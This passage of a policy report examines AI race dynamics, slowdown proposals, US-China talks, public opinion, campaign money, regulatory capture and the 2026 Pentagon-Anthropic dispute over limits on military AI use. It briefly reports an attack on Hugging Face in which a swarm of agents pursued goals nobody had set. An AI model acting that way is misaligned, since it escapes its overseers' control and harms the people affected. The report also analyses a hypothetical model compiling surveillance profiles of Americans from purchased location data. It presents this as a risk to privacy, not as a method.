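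Take two teams with *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1. Team A happens to have a capability of 1.2 and Team B has 0.9.

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose *s* = *µ*/2*e* = 0.75. Team A wins, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*e* + 1). Team A chooses 0.6 and wins, with a 40 per cent risk.
- If both know both capabilities, Team A's safety level is the gap between them divided by *e*, which is 0.3. It wins, with a 70 per cent risk.

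The last result occurs because Team A knows its rival is close and takes a greater risk to stay ahead. If Team A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.7. Team B would then cut its own safety to just under 0.2 to beat that score, because a chance of almost one in five is better than the zero it gets if Team A wins. At a safety level of 0.3, Team A scores 0.9, which Team B could match only by dropping every precaution.

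These are the risks for one pair of capabilities. Averaging over all possible draws with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
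| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. A low *µ* makes it more dangerous because skill then matters less and skipping precautions matters more. Adding teams usually increases the risk too. The risk is also higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, but if enmity is low, it can be slightly safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

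These numbers depend on several assumptions. The race has one finish line, and only the winner's safety matters. Each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, although in practice some precautions barely slow development and an unreliable AI system is of little use to an army. The teams also race only once, and nobody can inspect them, punish them or hold them to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could build trust, merge or agree to move away from the equilibrium.

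The model gives some support for keeping capabilities secret, but less for keeping overseers out, because the danger in the model comes from rivals knowing about each other's capabilities. An auditor who inspects a company's precautions and keeps its capabilities confidential does not tell a competitor how close the race is.

The model also suggests how a false alarm like the missile gap could increase the risk of disaster. Suppose that Team A is 0.9 ahead but believes its lead is only 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues do not model such mistakes, but if Team A followed their formula, it would accept a 70 per cent risk of disaster when a 10 per cent risk would have been enough to win.

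### Slowing down together

If racing makes everyone cut back on safety, the competitors could try to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

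In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and said companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue goals nobody had set. He argued that an extra year or two of work on making models behave as intended could now greatly reduce the risk. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

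His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

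Amodei accepts much of the supremacy argument. He has said that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei agrees with Clayton that the lead matters but, unlike Clayton, favors constraints.

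Anthropic's chief executive also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed to slow everyone down. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. His objection is persuasive about who should set the limits, but it doesn't address whether limits are needed, and outside evaluators would be a check on Anthropic too.

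The usual reply to any plan for slowing down is that somebody will cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies. In this game theory model, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes the same point about countries, arguing that no inspector could verify China's compliance and that an agreement would in practice slow only the United States.

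This reply is strongest on verification, because software is easier to hide than a missile silo. It is weaker in assuming that China would keep advancing at the same pace, since Chinese companies gain so much from American models. An agreement could also change what each side stands to gain from cheating. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and want the United States to threaten to cut trade to get a mutual deal. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate while denying it chips.

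A threat can also make the race worse. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke a response. China's state-run *Global Times* reacted this way to his proposal, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

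After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but they have so far not agreed to a slowdown. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Four days later, Trump said he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

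The talks went ahead anyway. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that US-China relations will allow much more. He told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

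Even a modest warning channel between the United States and China needs domestic oversight. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. American officials cannot warn Beijing about a runaway agent if its developer has not told them about it.

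## Public opinion, lobbying and the movement of staff

Officials who want to race ahead in AI and critics who want to slow down both claim to serve the public interest. The phrase can mean what people say they want, what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, or what elected bodies decide.

In 2026 voters and the president disagreed over data centres. In an NBC News exit poll for the November midterm elections, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. President Trump strongly supported building more. It is harder to say what the third group, well-informed residents, would want. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 28 per cent mentioned harm to the environment,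 15 per cent noise and other effects on daily life, and 10 per cent higher utility bills. These effects differ from site to site. More people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A resident who knew the figures for each site might therefore accept one data centre and reject another.

Voters cannot form an informed view of national security contracts when they are not allowed to read the terms, so claims that the public supports or opposes a classified partnership are largely guesswork. Senator Warren's letter to Hegseth suggests that Congress was poorly informed too.

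### What people say about AI

In recent polls, Americans have expressed more worry than enthusiasm about AI. In September 2026, 70 per cent of more than 7,000 adults told NBC News (2026) that they were more worried than excited about it. In an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll later that month, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good (quoted in Political Wire, 2026).

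CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September poll, found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. Most worried that models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent preferred stricter guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

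Support for regulation extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. The Chinese result suggests that Western publics are not alone in wanting restraint, but people in China may be careful about what they tell a survey, and public opinion has less influence on policy there than in a democracy.

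In the same survey, respondents who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, although other differences between them and the other respondents may explain this. Support for regulation did not clearly vary with trust in technology companies, trust in government or political ideology.

The wording of such questions limits what we can learn from the answers. The statement "AI requires regulation" leaves out drawbacks and rival countries, so respondents can agree without deciding how much delay they would accept. Someone who believed strict rules would let China overtake the United States might answer differently. Respondents can also easily say AI development is too fast when they are not asked what they would give up to slow it.

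These questions also concern AI or data centres in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about military use. In CBS News' (2026) exit poll, most voters thought the United States had been wrong to attack Iran, but a voter could think so without knowing that the armed forces had used a frontier developer's model in the war.

### The November 2026 exit poll

In the NBC exit poll, 23 per cent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) concluded that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

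Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, got a very different result. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying in a webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". The two findings can both be right, because a voter who rates each issue separately can call all of them major, whereas a voter who has to say what drove the decision will probably name the economy. The 56 per cent for data centres is also less impressive given that roughly nine in ten voters in the CBS exit poll called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living.

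But Buchanan's respondents did care about AI. When his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies.

The CBS and NBC results may not be independent. According to CBS News, the research company SSRS conducted one exit poll in 2025 for six news organisations, including both of these. If they kept that arrangement in 2026, the agreement between their results that year does not corroborate either one. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, also warns readers to treat exit polls as estimates, especially before pollsters adjust them to the final results.

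An exit poll cannot show that data centres changed anyone's vote. In the August survey described by The Conversation, 48 per cent of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting intention after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them, which would mean that their politics shaped their view of data centres.

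Local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on the question itself. Mills reports that opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 contests. These results clearly show where people do not want data centres, but not what rules they want for the models inside, let alone for a model on a classified network.

### Campaign money on both sides

In the United States, wealthy people and companies can influence AI policy by giving unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that may campaign for or against candidates but may not give them money directly. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in 2026, and people from rival frontier developers financed both.

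Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First supports stricter rules, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that it received $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. The two sides disagree mainly over whether one federal law should override state AI laws, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* explains.

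Their biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI regulation law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge, using federal election records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost even though the side that wanted regulation spent almost twice as much.

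Public First says it spent more than $63 million over the whole election. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of those candidates held safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In one late exception, committees linked to the industry spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

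Winning candidates also may not do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation.

Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the election, nearly four times the two networks' combined total, according to NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that roughly $224 million went to supporting Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race. Musk's company SpaceX is one of the Pentagon's classified-network suppliers. His donations covered many causes, and the totals do not show that he gave to win contracts, but few other Pentagon suppliers have an owner whose money matters so much to the governing party.

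Money may have more effect on bills that never pass. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents need to persuade only a minority of senators. Outsiders will struggle to detect this influence, because a senator who quietly drops a bill leaves little evidence of why.

Finding out who paid can also be hard. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

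### Lobbying, protest and a new name

Companies also lobby officials directly, sometimes in favor of regulation. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed federal testing of advanced models, then wrote to California's governor in support of annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such support may be sincere, but it also gives a company a say in how the tests and audits are designed, which is useful even if the company expects to pass them.

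Employees have less money but can refuse to do the work. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the clearest case of staff changing a company's military business. Since then Google has been less willing to yield to staff. In April 2024 it dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in 2026 it took on classified work for the Pentagon despite staff objections.

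Employee protest can still succeed on other matters. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI employees over the campaign against Bores. He could drop a personal donation without breaking a contract or losing a customer, but a company that withdraws from classified work now has to consider what the government did to Anthropic.

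The government also tries to shape public opinion. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order's stated reason for the new name is the growing capabilities of AI systems, while Hindustan Times says the aim was to counter the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

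The order does not change what agencies may do with AI. It defines "super intelligence" as the same technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, and agencies need not revise existing contracts or regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

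The new name makes public debate more confusing because it covers both a chatbot that drafts travel forms and the superintelligence that Aschenbrenner writes about. Someone looking for federal records on military AI will now have to search for both the old term, used in old contracts, and the new one, used in new reports.

### What it takes to prove regulatory capture

Critics often describe the ties between AI companies and the government as regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of a regulated industry, through that industry's own intent and action. They think people make the accusation too easily, and they ask for three kinds of evidence:

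1. An account of the public interest that others can test and dispute.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry that was intended to cause the shift and could plausibly explain it.

A meeting, a donation or a new job does not by itself prove capture. Capture is hard to prove, particularly where the relevant decisions are classified, so a lack of proof does not mean that none occurred. The Pentagon is mainly a customer of frontier developers and only partly their regulator. Capture there would mean buying more from a company, or checking the company's products less, than the public interest requires.

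#### Officials who join OpenAI

OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who knows how the Army buys technology from his work on reforming military procurement as Secretary of the Army. His new job includes advising public- and private-sector partners on policy changes that would help them use AI in national security, according to Business Standard.

To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would need to identify a decision that Driscoll made in OpenAI's favour while in office, or a later Pentagon decision that resulted from his advice. The announcement of his appointment is evidence of neither. He may also have less influence on the Pentagon's current leaders than his old title suggests. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI appoints ex-US Army secretary to national security role* notes that he resigned after reported disagreements with Defense Secretary Hegseth.

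Caroline Zier joined OpenAI after more than 15 years in defence policy, most recently as deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. Broadband Breakfast reports that she now leads the company's strategic initiatives on national security. Her hiring gave OpenAI knowledge of how the defence secretary's office works, but it is not evidence that the office has treated the company more leniently as a result.

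The likelier danger, which is harder to document, is that an official who hopes to work for a frontier developer one day may avoid offending it, even without any offer or conversation. Nobody would need to break a rule, and the official might not even be aware of doing it.

#### Executives who join the Army

People also move from technology companies into the military. On 13 June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted them to advise it on adopting new technology.

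This arrangement creates a more direct conflict of interest than Driscoll's job, because serving executives advised a customer while their companies were selling to it. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement. The timing looks bad, but the dates alone do not show that Weil had any part in the agreement, which the two sides must have negotiated before he became an officer. To judge whether the reservists influenced purchases, an overseer would need to know which meetings they attended and which subjects they had to stay out of.

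#### Nvidia's chips and its chief executive

Nvidia, which also supplies the Pentagon's classified networks, comes closer to meeting the standard. It designs the chips that most frontier models run on, and it needs Commerce Department licences to sell advanced chips to China.

The administration's own aim of staying ahead of China is a public interest against which others can test its policy. That policy moved in Nvidia's favour in December 2025, when, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both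 of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

The policy change Nvidia wanted came after a lobbying campaign, but it is still an inference that the lobbying caused it. Trump may have wanted the sales to help trade talks with Beijing. Supporters of chip exports argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and if that is right, the policy served the public interest as well as Nvidia's. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

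Commerce's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, raises a similar question. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed to its list of companies subject to export restrictions and tightened the rules on renting restricted chips abroad, so it is probably not fully captured by the industry.

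That same month the president intervened in the running of Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November, after the board had begun investigating reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President Vance then pressed the directors to change course, and the board had reinstated Huang by 23 November.

The president's pressure on the board is public knowledge, and the speed of the reversal suggests that it worked. But this is evidence of a politician influencing a company, the opposite of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. The president's reasons remain unclear, and five Democratic senators have said Americans deserve to know them. If Huang believes he owes his job to the president, he may find it harder to refuse the administration a favour, such as looser terms for military use of Nvidia's models.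 Commerce officials must also now decide on licences for a company whose chief executive the president personally restored.

### The case for people who know both worlds

Agencies and companies reply that they need people with experience in both government and industry. Driscoll's job at OpenAI includes teaching its staff what security institutions require in practice, since an engineer who has never seen a command post may well build a tool that fails there. Similarly, a Pentagon official who has never trained a model will struggle to tell a real safety test from a sales presentation.

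Overseers also need staff who have worked for frontier developers. A congressional committee that refused to hire them would have to rely on the developers' own explanations.

This is a good argument for letting people move between government and industry, but they can do so without advising on purchases from their own employer. The government can keep a reservist out of any decision that affects his company and publish a record of his meetings. Federal law already restricts former senior officials' contact with their old department on a new employer's behalf for at least a year, though it generally allows them to help that employer plan its strategy from the first day.

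## Who may set limits on military use of AI

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier, or only the government, may rule out military uses of AI that the law allows. Arguably, Congress should decide instead, since neither a company's usage policy nor an official's reading of the law is a public rule.

### From contract talks to a designation

The Pentagon had worked within Anthropic's limits since 2024. The company's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While the limits applied, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then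 gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded drafts by email from December until early March.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand general policy, ordering officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). This term lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it. Defense One (2026) explains that AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general, not a stricter one specific to AI. Hegseth also wanted new models in service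 within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as their makers intend.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might make it supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

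Amodei refused on 26 February. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns. Amodei (2026) explained the two exclusions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. He also pointed out that the Pentagon's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

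At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation a little over an hour later. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, one under a defence procurement statute known as section 3252 and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That is hard to reconcile with the memorandum he had signed two days earlier, which called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

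A district court set aside the section 3252 designation in August, and an appeals court upheld the FASCSA one in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the government opposes the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### What OpenAI agreed to

On the night of 26 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he would seek the same two limits as Anthropic, according to a magazine report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He reached a deal a day later. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the problem that had led Anthropic to lose it.

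OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. The contract clauses it quotes are narrower. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the restriction doesn't apply where none of these requires it.

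The main policy on the subject, the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous non-lawyers who consulted an expert in national security law, objects that the Pentagon can interpret the directive as it likes and rewrite it at any time.

OpenAI replies that its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two sides signed. The published clauses only partly support this. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but the clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. If the new version requires human control in fewer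 cases, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which version applies.

In July OpenAI published principles that also cover its existing Pentagon work. It will not support systems that find and attack targets without "appropriate" human authorisation, but does not require a person to approve each action. A commander could choose the type of target, the area and the number of hours, and let the weapon pick individual targets. Anthropic's exclusion would probably bar that weapon. But Amodei presents this exclusion as a judgement about today's models and says that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. The two companies therefore disagree more about what to allow now than about autonomous weapons in principle.

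| | Anthropic's exclusions | OpenAI's contract, as amended in March 2026 | OpenAI's July 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance at home | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | No "unauthorized or unconstrained" mass collection, analysis or monitoring |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No attacks without "appropriate" human authorisation and human-set limits |
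| Automated decisions about people | No separate exclusion | No high-stakes decisions where the same rules require human approval | No automated decisions with direct consequences for a person's rights, liberty or safety |
| Ranking targets for an officer to approve | No bar | No bar | Possible after "heightened scrutiny" |

None of these limits would have prohibited the hypothetical strike in which an officer approved the building at the top of a model's list.

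### A hard case for "lawful": purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon agency buys the location histories of a million phones in the United States from a data broker. A frontier developer's model matches each phone to a home address and writes a profile of its owner that lists their workplace, church, doctor and attendance at protests.

US law seems to permit much government surveillance that uses purchased data. Amodei writes that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Astral Codex Ten concludes that agencies can mostly analyse purchased data as they please.

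The law is stricter about other ways of getting information. An agency generally needs a court's permission to wiretap an American. According to Astral Codex Ten, an agency may not set out to collect Americans' communications in bulk, but it may keep what it picks up while pursuing foreign targets and search that material for particular people. The Posse Comitatus Act separately restricts the armed forces' role in domestic law enforcement.

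It is less clear when agencies need a warrant for data they buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company. Astral Codex Ten treats the ruling as the main exception to the freedom to analyse purchased data. But the police in that case had demanded the records, and the Court did not decide whether they would need a warrant to buy similar data from a willing broker. It is also unclear whether combining records that an agency could lawfully buy one by one counts as a "search" under the Constitution.

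The agency's own lawyers would answer these questions first, probably in secret, and people who never learn of their profiles cannot challenge the answer in court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush's lawyers claimed he could authorise the bulk collection of phone and internet records without warrants. Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the programme, and it later continued under court supervision. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

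AI makes the gap in the law more serious because it removes most of the labour of compiling profiles. If an analyst needed an hour for each profile, a million profiles would take about 500 years of full-time work. At an assumed price of ten cents a profile, a model could produce them for $100,000. It could also go beyond a keyword search, such as by finding people who discuss a dissident without using his name. If it linked 1 per cent of the phones to the wrong person, 10,000 profiles would contain a stranger's movements.

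If a contract allowed "any lawful use" with no other limits, the agency could go ahead once its lawyers approved. Anthropic's exclusion is aimed at this case, which Amodei used as his example. OpenAI's original terms barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", and an agency could argue that openly sold data is not private.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened the terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal data. As written, this is broader than a ban on mass surveillance because it also protects individuals. But it covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency that bought the data to look for foreign spies might describe the profiles of Americans as a by-product.

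The amendment also covers only one customer. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), written from inside OpenAI, welcomes the new wording and notes that the contract has nothing to do with the FBI or immigration enforcement. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. These agencies have more reason than most to want such profiles, so the terms of any future contracts with them matter a great deal.

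OpenAI's July principles leave agencies more room than the amendment does. They exclude "unauthorized or unconstrained" mass analysis, but an agency could authorise its own programme and write some constraints for it. They also prohibit inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage people, but whether that prohibition applies depends on what the agency later does with the profiles.

### The argument for government control

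Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that elected leaders should answer for military decisions, that a supplier's limits amount to a veto over operations, and that the law already provides the limits the public needs.

Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company". He is right about command of the armed forces, but his point is less reassuring when AI is used in secret, because voters can't judge those uses at an election.

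Whether Anthropic wanted a veto is disputed. Michael told the district court that the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Nobody should have to phone a company for an exception during a missile attack. But Anthropic could not have switched Claude off if the Pentagon had ignored the red lines, because it had no access to the deployed model.

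A better version of the argument is about planning. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that military users face uncertainty when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). A planner cannot build an operation around a tool that might refuse part of the job. The appeals court also said that suppliers shape every new version of a model and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

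Existing law is not enough in the location-data case, because the executive branch would buy the data, interpret the law and decide who could know about it. This is the most serious objection to government control, since the only limit on the government would be its own opinion of what is legal.

Defenders can reply that courts, inspectors general and Congress check the executive, while a company answers mainly to its owners. They can add that the Pentagon has only a few frontier developers to choose from. If all of them refused the same uses, they would be setting national policy without having been elected. This was a realistic possibility in February. Altman was seeking the same red lines as Anthropic, and more than 100 Google employees asked for similar limits on Gemini, Fortune reported. These are good reasons not to let suppliers make the final decision, but they don't make "lawful"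 an adequate limit by itself.

### The argument for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic's defenders argue first from the developer's knowledge of its models. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Defenders also appeal to freedom of contract, since a company that may decline all government business can presumably offer to do part of it.

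Technical knowledge supports the exclusion of autonomous weapons more strongly than the exclusion of surveillance. Anthropic has tested how often Claude makes mistakes, which bears directly on its use in weapons. The company also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its main worry was that AI would be too good at surveillance. That is a judgement about politics and privacy, on which engineers have no special authority.

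Companies also have commercial motives. An April court order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), noted evidence that Anthropic had gained from its refusal. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that the company was second in the App Store. Companies can also reverse their policies, as Google and OpenAI did when they dropped their bans on military work.

These objections do not defeat freedom of contract, since a supplier does not need expertise or pure motives to turn down a job. The customer is equally free to choose another supplier. Amodei accepted this and offered to help the Pentagon switch. But a supplier can limit only what it sells itself, and the Pentagon found a more accommodating supplier the same day.

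A supplier's right to refuse is also worth little if using it can ruin the company. Anthropic told the district court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Under the presidential memorandum of June, agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

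### The argument for legislation

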